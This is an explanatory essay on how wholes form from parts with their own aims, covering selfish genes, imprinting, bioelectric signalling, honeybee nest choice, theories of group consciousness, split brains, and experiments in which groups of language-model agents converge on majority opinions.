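Genes within a single cell can conflict too. An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and normally passes each copy to half of its offspring. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that improve their own transmission at the expense of other genes, sometimes harming the organism as well.

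A simplified case shows how such a gene can spread. Suppose an ordinary animal has 100 offspring, and 50 of them inherit any particular gene copy. A selfish copy changes the animal's behaviour so that it has only 80 offspring, but 75 per cent of them inherit the copy. The selfish copy is therefore passed to 60 offspring instead of 50, so it spreads even though each animal that carries it has fewer offspring.

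The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a "parliament of genes" would stop this. Most genes gain nothing from the selfish gene and lose from the harm it does, so selection favours any of them that can suppress it. The majority tends to win because it has many more places in the genome where a suppressor could arise.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) turns this argument into a mathematical model. A suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's number of offspring by less than the selfish gene does. If the suppressor in the example above reduces it by 5, an animal with both genes has 95 offspring instead of 80, so the suppressor spreads. The selfish gene then loses its advantage and disappears. But if the selfish gene had reduced the number by only 3, the suppressor would not have spread. The model therefore predicts that organisms will suppress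 strong selfish genes but not weak ones. It also predicts that selection will often make weak selfish genes stronger, because stronger ones usually spread faster, until a suppressor can spread.

This is a good explanation of why animals mostly behave as though all their genes had the same interests. It depends on suppression doing little harm to the organism, which Scott and West think is likely when it only involves silencing one gene. It also covers only genes that gain by distorting some trait of the organism. Others gain more directly, such as a fruit fly gene that disrupts the development of sperm that don't carry it. And the other genes don't always suppress a selfish gene quickly. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

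### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

Some conflicts continue inside healthy animals. In mammals, certain genes are active only when inherited from the father, and others only when inherited from the mother, which biologists call genomic imprinting. The most widely accepted explanation is a theory by the biologist David Haig, which *Do social insects support Haig's kin theory* summarises.

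Suppose a female has offspring by several males. A gene copy that a fetus inherits from its mother has an even chance of being in each of her other offspring, so a fetus that takes too much from her can reduce the number of those copies that survive. The copy from the father is probably absent from offspring that other males fathered. Selection on the father's copy therefore favours a fetus that takes more than selection on the mother's copy would favour.

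In a hypothetical example, the father's copy of a growth factor gene does best if the fetus makes 10 units in total, and the mother's copy does best with 8. If each copy starts by making 4, selection favours fathers' copies that make more and mothers' copies that make less, until the mother's copy makes none and the father's copy makes 10. *Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* gives the general result that the copy favouring the lower total falls silent. For a gene that restrains growth, the mother's copy stays active.

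So a gene's total output settles at exactly the level that is best for one of its two copies, not at a compromise between them, and any balance comes from other genes that work in the opposite direction. Experiments with mice fit this account well. Mice without *Igf2*, a growth gene that is active when it comes from the father, are unusually small, according to *The role and interaction of imprinted genes in human fetal growth*. Mice without *Igf2r*, which restrains growth and is active when it comes from the mother, are unusually large. A normal mouse apparently depends on both genes, so winning this conflict would badly harm either side.

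The theory probably doesn't explain all imprinting. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* points out that many genes remain imprinted at stages when the young should no longer need parental care. But the growth genes are strong evidence that an organism can act as one agent while some of its parts work against each other throughout development. Such an organism limits the effects of the conflict without removing it.

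### Cells joined by electrical signals

Shared genes explain why a body's cells gain little by cheating, but not how the cells coordinate. The biologist Michael Levin thinks they do so largely through electrical signalling. Cells keep a voltage across their outer membranes, and many connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, channels that let charged particles and small molecules pass straight from one cell to the next.

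In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), Levin proposes that these channels blur the boundary between cells. A signal that arrives through a gap junction does not show which cell it came from, so the receiving cell responds as if the signal were its own. Stress may work similarly. A cell in poor conditions releases molecules that its neighbours also use as internal stress signals. The neighbours then change their behaviour until the stress falls, which may help the first cell. On this account, a group of cells can pursue a goal that none could pursue alone, such as regrowing a leg and stopping when it is complete. Cancer is partly a breakdown of this connection, after which a cell pursues only its own small goals and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

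Levin's laboratory and others have tested the role of voltage in frog embryos. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, researchers injected a cancer-causing gene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo, which can lead to tumour-like growths. Making the inside of distant cells more negative than usual suppressed these growths. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, the laboratory used proteins that move charged particles when light shines on them, and could also remove growths that had already formed. One of these proteins had earlier restored a tadpole's ability to regrow its tail at an age when it normally can't, according to the same paper.

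These experiments show that voltage affects whether the growths form and that the cells involved can be far apart, but not that cancer results from isolation. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) reports that disrupting gap junctions directly caused significantly fewer tumours. If cancer were simply a loss of connection, it should have caused more. The effect was greatest when the disrupted junctions were far from the cells with the cancer-causing gene. It seems right that a network can also carry signals that encourage tumours, but allowing for this makes the theory much less useful for predicting the effect of cutting a connection.

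Some biologists object more generally to calling cells agents. They argue that we should explain apparently goal-directed behaviour by natural selection, and that calling it agency explains nothing further and yields no testable predictions. The frog experiments don't really answer this objection. *Xenopus Models of Cancer* reports a suggested mechanism in which the change in voltage makes the tumour take up more butyrate, a small molecule that slows cell division. If this is correct, we can explain the result without mentioning goals. To pass the test of the intentional stance, Levin needs cases in which the cells' supposed goals predict something we didn't already expect from their chemistry. Regrowth after an unfamiliar injury is more likely than cancer to provide such cases.

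His account of stress also depends on what selection has already done. A cell that exaggerated its stress could get more help than it needed, like the brain systems Alonso and colleagues describe. But exaggeration brings no genetic benefit among cloned cells, which is presumably why a cell can safely treat its neighbour's signal as its own. Unrelated cells that did this would be open to exploitation.

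A group can also split without any part cheating. In the model in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024), each part has a set of policies it can follow, and the whole has an identity only if at least one policy is in every set. For example, three parts that can follow policies {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} share policy 3. If a rule from above forbids policy 3, the three no longer share a policy, though the first two could still act together under policy 2. Bennett calls such a split "cancer-like", but only by analogy.

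### Switching at the same time

In an earlier example, two friends were stuck going separately to the worse of two restaurants because neither would gain by switching alone. Parts of a body could get stuck in the same way. Suppose ten cells can each be in state 0 or state 1. A cell suffers one unit of stress for every other cell in a different state, and outside conditions add three units to each cell in state 0. All ten start in state 0. A cell that switches alone escapes three units of stress but takes on nine, so it switches back. If all ten switch together, they escape the outside stress and take on none. Those that switch are better off only if at least eight switch together, so the group may not respond at all until its members switch at nearly the same time.

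Tissot, Levin and colleagues, in *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, use computer models to study how that alignment could arise. Their agents are deliberately simple and can only take one of two actions to reduce stress. The researchers add positive feedback on the timing of the agents' responses, which they loosely compare to how weakly connected oscillators synchronize. Groups of agents then suddenly begin to respond to outside stress as single units, and the system becomes measurably better at solving problems.

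Each group is an agent in the same minimal sense as its members, which is what Kulveit wanted from a theory of composite agents. The model also supports a claim by one of its designers, Watson (2023), that a whole can have more agency than its parts combined. The members don't have to change their aims or give anything up, because only the timing of their actions changes.

But better timing mainly helps when all the parts would gain from switching together. If outside conditions favoured state 1 for six of the ten cells and state 0 for the other four, a synchronised switch would still reduce the total stress, but those four would be worse off and would benefit from falling out of step. Tissot and colleagues suggest that their model may relate to how cells synchronise their reproduction in major transitions. That is plausible, though in living bodies shared genes would also have made it easier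 for the cells to stay in step.

### How honeybees choose a nest

When a honeybee colony outgrows its nest, a queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they cluster on a branch while several hundred scouts look for a new home. Each scout that finds a good site returns and performs a waggle dance to tell other bees where the site is. Different scouts dance for different sites, sometimes for days. The swarm has only one queen, so it can't split up and settle at several sites.

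Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported in 2012 how the scouts avoid a deadlock. They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. Scouts from one box tended to give a stop signal, a head-butt with a short buzz, to bees dancing for the other. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a paper on bees looking for food, explains that a single stop signal makes a dancer pause briefly but seldom ends the dance, while many together reduce recruitment.

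Stop signals help by widening a small lead. Suppose 52 bees are dancing for one box and 48 for the other. If both groups recruit equally well, their shares stay the same however large they grow. With stop signals, a meeting between rivals is equally likely to silence either, so both groups lose about the same number of dancers, say 25 each. That leaves 27 and 23, and if both groups then double, there are 54 and 46. Further rounds give 58 and 42, then 66 and 34, then 82 and 18. The lead doubles each round, even though neither box is better and no bee counts the dancers.

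*Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* finds that the form of inhibition strongly affects how well a colony adapts when conditions change. It compares stop signals between bees that favour different feeding sites with other arrangements, including one in which bees at the same site stop one another. Such groups closely resemble circuits of neurons, as *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* explains, because competing systems in a brain select a winner by inhibiting one another in much the same way.

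The scouts' disagreement is best described as a conflict of beliefs, because no scout gains from living in the site she herself found, and all of them do better if the swarm chooses a good one. But workers in the same colony have different genetic interests in whose eggs are raised, and they settle that conflict by destroying eggs rather than by dancing.

### What a newly assembled mind would lack

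Over millions of years, many ways of keeping parts together arose, and natural selection eliminated most of them. Bourke points out that we can't observe the lineages in which internal conflict led to extinction. Living organisms therefore show that parts with conflicting interests can form a lasting whole, but they are a poor guide to how often an attempt succeeds.

Partnerships between unrelated organisms are the closest precedents for a mind built from agents that already have different aims. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that another cell engulfed. They now reproduce only inside cells, and offspring usually inherit them from only one parent. Bourke lists the latter among the ways organisms have controlled conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* gives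 the more recent example of aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria that live inside them. In both cases, selection acted over many generations on partners whose descendants depended on each other. Newly combined agents would have no such history, even if they worked well together.

Agents can have conflicting aims even if they are all copies of the same agent, so copying alone wouldn't reproduce the benefits of starting from a single cell. For example, two copies might each want the whole cake for themselves. The cells of a young body avoid this problem because their genes spread equally well whichever cell produces the eggs. To get the same result, the designer would have to give the copies aims that don't depend on which copy is which.

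Stop signals would be easier to adopt, since they work as soon as the parts follow them. But they suit scout bees because the scouts share a goal. If each bee did best in the site she had found, a stop signal would only be a way to silence a rival, and selection would favour bees that kept dancing.

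## Can the whole be conscious if its parts have minds of their own?

A honeybee swarm chooses a nest much as a single animal might, and each scout may feel something as she dances. It is harder to tell whether the swarm feels anything. William James explained why in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If we packed a hundred feelings together, each would remain the same feeling, separate from the others. A consciousness belonging to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and James could not see how the first hundred would add up to it. He also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However close together the men stood, and however hard each thought of his word, James argued, nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence.

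If twelve men each know one word of a sentence and tell one another their words, each will have the whole sentence in mind, but there will still be no thirteenth thinker. Roelofs, in *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, describes the role of this difficulty, called the combination problem, in debates about panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. If minds can't combine, small amounts of consciousness in all matter would not help explain ours. Anyone who thinks conscious subagents could make up a conscious whole has the same problem.

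### How a whole could share its parts' experiences

Luke Roelofs argues in *Combining Minds* (2019) that minds can combine. In this view, a subject's experiences are sometimes nothing more than the experiences of the smaller subjects that compose it and the relations between them. In a review of the book, Schwitzgebel (2021) explains that Roelofs takes consciousness to combine roughly as mass does. If a woman weighs 70 kilos and her brain weighs 1.5, together they weigh 70 kilos, not 71.5, because the brain's mass is already part of hers. Likewise, the consciousness of a whole need not be an extra feeling on top of those of its parts.

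One objection is that experiences are private, so no two subjects can have the same one. Roelofs replies that this seems obvious only because we usually think of separate people. A narrower principle, that nobody can share an experience with someone entirely separate, would leave open whether a subject can share one with its own parts. For example, it seems natural to call both a woman and her brain conscious, though they share only one stream of experience.

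Having a conscious part isn't enough to make a whole conscious, since the solar system contains human brains and presumably feels nothing. Roelofs's *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* therefore proposes that a whole shares a part's experience to the extent that the part responds to, controls and coordinates with the rest of the whole. Suppose a body has one brain in its head and another in its foot. If the two brains control the body together, then on this view the body has both sets of experiences, and there are three subjects, the two brains and the body.

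This doesn't yet unify the whole's experience. Roelofs points out that two people could learn to steer one robot very well, yet their experiences might not be much more unified than those of people in an ordinary social interaction. Something else must join a sight in one brain to a sound in the other. Roelofs calls it "phenomenal binding", admits that this is only a name for something we don't understand, and suggests that the integration of information may be part of the answer. The theory gives good reasons to think that minds could combine, but it doesn't explain how James's twelve words would come together in one consciousness.

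### When the parts want opposite things

In *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*, Roelofs imagines that Jekyll and Hyde, the respectable doctor and the violent criminal of Stevenson's story, are both awake in one body. When someone asks its name, the body starts to say one name and interrupts itself with the other. When someone pricks its finger, there may be just one pain, which makes Hyde want revenge and Jekyll wonder why it happened.

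We could call Jekyll and Hyde two people because their desires are so different, or one person because they share so much. Roelofs thinks we don't have to choose, because each of them is a subject and so is the less unified whole that contains them. On this view, the whole feels the pain, the desire for revenge and the puzzlement.

Opposite desires don't prevent this, because one subject can feel drawn in two directions, as the woman at her desk does. But a whole can't take on everything about its parts. If Hyde enjoys a cruel fantasy without qualms, the whole has both his enjoyment and Jekyll's horror, so it has qualms. The horror may also change what the enjoyment is like. If it does, the whole doesn't quite share Hyde's experience, and James could ask where the altered experience came from. Masses don't have this problem, because an object's mass stays the same when it is weighed with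 others.

Roelofs thinks ordinary inner conflict differs from this case only in degree. Some of our desires resist our decisions, and a group of them may be more unified than the person as a whole. But such a group need not match any physical part of the brain. Members of a society have separate brains as well as separate personalities, but the parts of a mind need not be physically separate in this way. Even if Work and Sleep were subjects in Roelofs's sense, it would not follow that the woman has one conscious brain region for each.

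### Is the United States conscious?

Materialists hold that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that they should therefore accept that the United States, with people as some or all of its parts, probably has a stream of experience in addition to those of its members. Most materialists would reject this conclusion.

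He starts with rabbits, which most materialists consider conscious because rabbits are so much like us physically. Materialists should also accept that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies were very different. The universe is so large that it would be strange if only creatures with neurons felt anything.

Schwitzgebel imagines two kinds of alien made of separate parts. His "supersquids" think with their thousand tentacles, which communicate by light, so they can send their tentacles across the sea without losing their train of thought. His "antheads" look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects in place of neurons. The antheads admire Shakespeare's work, though none of the insects knows who he was. If both kinds of alien are conscious, a conscious whole can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can have minds of their own. If rabbits are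 conscious, a conscious whole also doesn't need to be very intelligent.

The remaining premise is that the United States has the properties materialists usually consider important. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Multiplying these, and counting only one three-hundredth of what the cells register as information from other people, also gives 10¹⁴ connections. The country also uses its information to pursue goals, which matters because a huge download wouldn't be conscious just because of its size. It responds to threats, counts its own population and announces its positions to other countries. Schwitzgebel considers it no less intelligent than a small mammal.

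The numerical comparison is very rough, since a cell in the eye that responds to a billboard is not much like a connection between neurons. A more serious weakness is that we attribute consciousness to rabbits because they resemble us physically, and to the aliens because they talk and write about their experiences. The United States does neither, unless we count what its citizens say about their own experiences. Schwitzgebel tries to address this with "squidbits", animals about as intelligent as rabbits whose limbs detach like a supersquid's. It seems right to call squidbits conscious, but partly because they are built like supersquids, which can tell us what they feel. The United States is not built like any creature that can do that.

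Still, a materialist should be able to explain what the country lacks. Dennett suggested to Schwitzgebel that the United States is so unlike a person that calling it conscious would be misleading. This would be a good answer if the question were whether to treat the country as an agent, since that depends on whether doing so helps us predict its behavior. But whether the country feels anything doesn't seem to depend on whether saying so is helpful.

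### What would a conscious whole need?

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, distinguishes experience from awareness, which means having information and being able to use it. Groups can certainly be aware in this sense. His own university enters something like sleep in the holidays, when its offices close and its email servers send automatic replies, but it would wake up if the press uncovered a scandal. To find out whether a group also has experiences, we need a principle that connects how a system works with what it feels.

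Several simple principles for deciding what is conscious fail. If every agent were conscious, even a thermostat might be conscious. If consciousness required a living brain like a mammal's, we would have to exclude intelligent aliens without knowing why, and we still couldn't explain the difference between being awake and being in a coma. Synchronised activity among neurons isn't enough, since it occurs in seizures during which people lose consciousness.

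In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988, many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a central workspace that makes it available to the rest of the system. Conflicting subagents fit the theory because they can compete for access to the workspace. If Sleep's signal of exhaustion enters it, Work can take the signal into account too. A group could also have a workspace, so List thinks the theory allows for group consciousness. It also allows the group's members to be conscious, although a subagent would presumably need its own workspace to be a conscious subject. Chalmers objects that the theory doesn't explain why widely available information should feel like anything.

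Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, is about physical causes instead. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another so much that we can't divide it into nearly independent halves. The measure of this is called Φ (phi). List uses a simplified definition, which looks for the weakest place to divide the system into two groups of components, A and B:

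Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

EI(B→A) measures how much A depends on B. We fix A's present state, set B's state at random, and measure the resulting uncertainty about A's next state in bits. The weakest division into two groups, A and B, has the lowest sum of EI(A→B) and EI(B→A) relative to the number of components in the smaller group.

For example, suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If we set either one at random, the other's next position is uncertain by one bit, so Φ is 1 + 1 = 2. If we put two such pairs side by side, the four switches together have a Φ of 0, because neither pair affects the other. Now suppose we add one link, so that a switch in the first pair takes the opposite of its partner's last position whenever a certain switch in the second pair is on. The four switches together now have a Φ of 1, while each pair still has 2.

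List argues that companies and states are more like the four switches than like a brain. Their departments are fairly independent, their central committees would keep much of their order even if some members began to act at random, and most of their information processing happens inside people's heads. He concludes that their Φ is probably above zero but far below a mouse's.

The point about committees is the least convincing of the three reasons. If half the members made random proposals and the others responded sensibly to each one, the responses would depend heavily on the proposals, so orderly behaviour does not show that Φ is low. The other two reasons are better, but they depend on how existing groups are organised. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle have the integration that consciousness might require, and List himself allows for this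 in science fiction.

Some evidence supports integrated information theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but apparently produces no consciousness, and its organisation seems to give it a much lower Φ. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is complex and widespread in people who are awake, but more local or uniform in people who have lost consciousness. These results support a link between consciousness and integration in human brains, but they don't show that any sufficiently integrated system would be conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a system that would have a very high Φ while doing nothing but mechanical arithmetic. List replies that his own argument needs only the weaker claim that a high Φ is necessary for a high degree of consciousness.

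### Testing the two theories against each other

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of the two theories in *Nature*. Supporters of each theory had agreed in advance on what it predicted, and researchers who favoured neither theory ran the experiments. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while watching for particular targets. The researchers used brain scans, magnetic recordings and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes that surgeons had already implanted.

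Integrated information theory predicted that areas towards the back of the cortex would stay active and in synchrony for as long as a picture was shown. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony. The prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of picture but little about some of its other visible features, and there was generally no burst when the picture vanished.

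Both theories therefore got some predictions right and others wrong. The pictures were all easy to see, so the experiment didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception. It also didn't measure Φ. The predictions were about particular areas of the human brain, and a supporter of either theory could change them without giving up the theory's main idea. A group's workspace would not be in anyone's prefrontal cortex, so we can learn very little from the results about whether a group with a workspace would be conscious.

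### Are there good reasons to forbid minds within minds?

If a conscious being can't have conscious parts, the United States isn't conscious and neither is any whole made of conscious subagents. Hilary Putnam adopted a similar rule in the 1960s, that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can separately feel pain. The only reason he gave was that he wanted to exclude swarms of bees. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out a strange consequence of this kind of rule. If tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and did exactly what some of your neurons had done, you would lose consciousness while behaving and talking as before.

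Integrated information theory has a more selective rule, the exclusion postulate. When one system is part of another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. In the example with the switches, each pair would be conscious and the four together would not. Even a company with a substantial Φ would be unconscious as long as its members' brains had a higher Φ.

Schwitzgebel objects that this makes consciousness depend on the wrong things. If an election became so large and complicated that the country's Φ approached that of its voters' brains, at some point one more postal vote would make every voter unconscious, though none of them would act differently or notice anything wrong.

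Tononi defends the postulate partly with Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to. But it isn't clear what this principle requires when one thing is part of another. We accept that a hydrogen atom exists even though we also believe in its proton and electron. Supporters of the theory also argue that every experience has definite limits, so the system that has the experience must have definite limits too. That seems reasonable, but two overlapping systems could each have definite limits.

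Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a more limited rule. A whole lacks a conscious state that its organisation would normally give it if two conditions hold. The first is that at least one part has a role that requires it to think consciously about the whole. The second is that the whole would lose the necessary organisation if no part had such a role. This rule allows antheads to be conscious, because their insects know nothing about antheads and could be replaced by neurons that do the same work, but it excludes the United States, which would stop functioning as a country if nobody thought about it.

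Kammerer supports the rule by appealing to simplicity. We shouldn't call something conscious if other minds already explain its behaviour, which is why we don't attribute feelings to a puppet. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel replies that we could perhaps also explain human behaviour without mentioning our minds, by describing cells. And explanations in terms of the group are often simpler. Saying that an army landed at a certain place because that place offered the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than describing the motives of every general and private.

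Groups are also less like puppets than Kammerer's argument suggests. A puppet does what one person intends, but the group of three employees in Pettit's example favoured a sacrifice that none of them wanted. Their votes and the procedure for combining them still explain the result, but no member holds the group's judgement.

Schwitzgebel also imagines Leo, who monitors video for a conscious group without knowing that the group exists. He learns about it and carries on as before. Later he becomes depressed and keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to lose its sight. His thoughts about the group now seem necessary for his work, so by Kammerer's rule the group might stop seeing consciously until he cheers up, even though he processes the video exactly the same way throughout. Kammerer could say that these thoughts aren't necessary, since Leo did the work without them before. But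 if the rule is too strict about what counts as necessary, it may never apply.

Under this rule, conscious subagents that negotiate over how to form a whole might form an unconscious one, because they have to think about what they are doing, while cells that respond only to their neighbours could form a conscious one. It is hard to see why the parts' knowledge should make this difference if the organisation is otherwise the same. All these rules still seem attractive mainly because they exclude groups that most people already believe are unconscious.

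### Split brains

The two halves of a human brain normally communicate through the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres. Surgeons have cut this band in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began studying these patients in the 1960s.

What a person sees to the left of where they are looking goes first to the brain's right hemisphere, and speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. When the researchers briefly showed a word on the left, patients often said they had seen nothing. Yet they could use their left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, to pick out the object the word named. In a later experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. With his right hand he chose a picture of a chicken, and with his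 left hand he chose a shovel. Although his speaking hemisphere apparently had no access to the snowy scene, he explained that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

These experiments measure which information can guide which response, but they don't directly measure how many subjects there are. The patient may be two subjects, one of whom can talk, or one subject who can't bring together everything he sees. The right hemisphere may also understand words and choose objects without experiencing anything. Outside the laboratory, the patients mostly behave like anyone else, which makes it odd to say that two people are present. Thomas Nagel considered these possibilities in 1971 and concluded that there may be no whole number of minds that such a patient has.

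In 2017, Pinto and colleagues questioned the usual description of these patients after testing two people who had undergone surgery to separate their hemispheres. Both could report when something appeared anywhere in their field of view and could locate it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This was also true when they were confident of their answers. But they couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

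Critics, including Gazzaniga, suggested other explanations. Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, deeper connections remain after the operation, and one hemisphere can cue the other by moving the eyes or head. The results are good evidence that the two halves can coordinate their responses. Roelofs's two people in one robot could coordinate theirs too, so coordination doesn't show that there is one subject.

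A small remaining connection between the hemispheres may make a large difference to a brain's unity. In 2025, Santander and colleagues reported on brain scans of patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely or partly. In patients with a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated than normal. In a patient who still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back, coordination was close to normal, and tests did not find the usual signs of a split brain. This result comes from only one patient, and coordinated activity isn't the same as unified experience, but it suggests that a brain's unity doesn't decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut.

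It also makes minds harder to count. Suppose surgeons could cut or restore the fibres one at a time. If there must always be either one subject or two, then at some point a single fibre would have to make the difference. Roelofs avoids this by allowing both hemispheres and the whole brain to be subjects throughout. Only the unity between the hemispheres changes, and it can change gradually.

### Twins with connected brains

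Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which passes information from the senses to the cortex. Schwitzgebel mentions them as a possible real case of subjects who overlap.

In 2011, Susan Dominus described the twins in *The New York Times Magazine*. When they were two, a doctor covered Krista's eyes, placed electrodes on her scalp and flashed a light into Tatiana's eyes. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the visual part of Krista's brain, and the test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. The family had noticed that Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana didn't, and that Tatiana would try to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it.

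The electrical test shows that signals from one twin's eyes affect the other's brain, but not whether the twins share a single experience or each has a similar one of her own. The ketchup story is an anecdote, but if it is accurate, it resembles Roelofs's example of the pricked finger, because one taste produced two opposite reactions. Everyone reasonably treats the twins as two people, since they have different preferences and talk to each other. Nobody knows how to test whether there is also a third subject that includes them both.

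### Whose interests count?

List thinks only individual people, and perhaps some animals, matter morally for their own sake. An oil company can be responsible for a spill, but its rights must ultimately serve the rights and interests of individuals. He had already argued for this distinction with Pettit, and now supports it by arguing that groups have little or no consciousness. The argument also depends on the premise that only conscious beings have interests that matter in themselves. Someone who thinks having aims is enough could also be concerned for an unconscious company. Schwitzgebel says he doesn't know whether a company such as ExxonMobil would have rights if it were conscious.

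If both the whole and its parts are conscious, we need to avoid counting the same experience twice. Suppose a hundred conscious subagents each have a slight pain. If the whole also has a pain, and James was right that this would be a new feeling, there are a hundred and one pains to relieve. If Roelofs is right, the whole may only share the hundred we have counted. But feeling all hundred at once might be agony even if no part suffers much, and we would miss that agony if we only asked each part how it feels.

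The interests of the whole and its parts can also conflict. Jekyll and Hyde together might have a calmer life if a therapist merged them, but Hyde as he is now might not survive. Roelofs takes no position on whether people with several personalities should try to become more unified, and notes that some consider being multiple a normal way to live. Losing Hyde may be no worse than losing a bad habit if he is only a pattern in one person's desires, but if he is a subject, his objection to being merged deserves some weight, though not necessarily enough to let him go on hurting people.

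If the exclusion postulate is true, merged agents would stop feeling anything once the whole had a higher Φ than any of them. Connecting two people's brains closely enough might therefore end both their conscious lives and start a third. If the postulate is false, the two people and the whole might all be conscious. In either case, the bodies might behave as before and report that nothing was wrong.

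## Do groups of AI agents show signs of becoming one agent?

AI agents are easy to connect because they communicate in text, whereas nobody can join two people's brains to see whether one mind results. Researchers can run the same group of agents hundreds of times, change one thing, and read almost everything its members write. Such experiments are a good way to find out whether a group acts as one agent, though they can't settle whether it feels anything.

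### Agreeing about nothing

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested whether AI agents would agree when they had no reason to prefer either of two options. Each agent in a group was a copy of the same language model, and half the group started with each opinion. The researchers used letters such as "k" and "z" as the opinions instead of real words, because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". At every step, they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and nobody told them to agree.

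The study used ten models: Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. *Science Advances* published it in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have since appeared.

For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion roughly followed the formula

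P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of the group holds the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. The change from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1. Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of how the atoms in a magnet line up.

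A majority may stop growing before it becomes unanimous. If the majority force, β, is 1.5, a large group settles with about 93 per cent on one side. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that full agreement takes a β of about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force to agree fully, but in most of the models the force weakened as the group grew. The largest group that could agree in a reasonable time had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

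Researchers disagree about why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a reanalysis of several such simulations, argues that perception sets the limit.

When three-quarters of a group hold one opinion, an agent shown a list of the group's opinions adopts it regardless of the group's size, but a slim majority becomes harder to detect as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had looked at something similar and found no major difference in simple counting tasks when they varied the model or the length of the list. In either case, the limit seems to come from how one agent responds to a list, and it may not apply to other kinds of agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number by exchanging messages. The agents had no preference among the numbers, yet they often failed to agree, especially in larger groups,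 usually because they stalled or ran out of time.

Even a group that always agrees may have no aims. We can already predict from the majority force that fifty copies of GPT-4 Turbo will be unanimous, just as we can predict that a magnet's atoms will line up, without saying that the copies "want" to agree. The prediction test for collective agency requires showing that a group would change its choice to get something. The experiment couldn't show this because nothing depended on which letter the agents chose. De Marzo similarly calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

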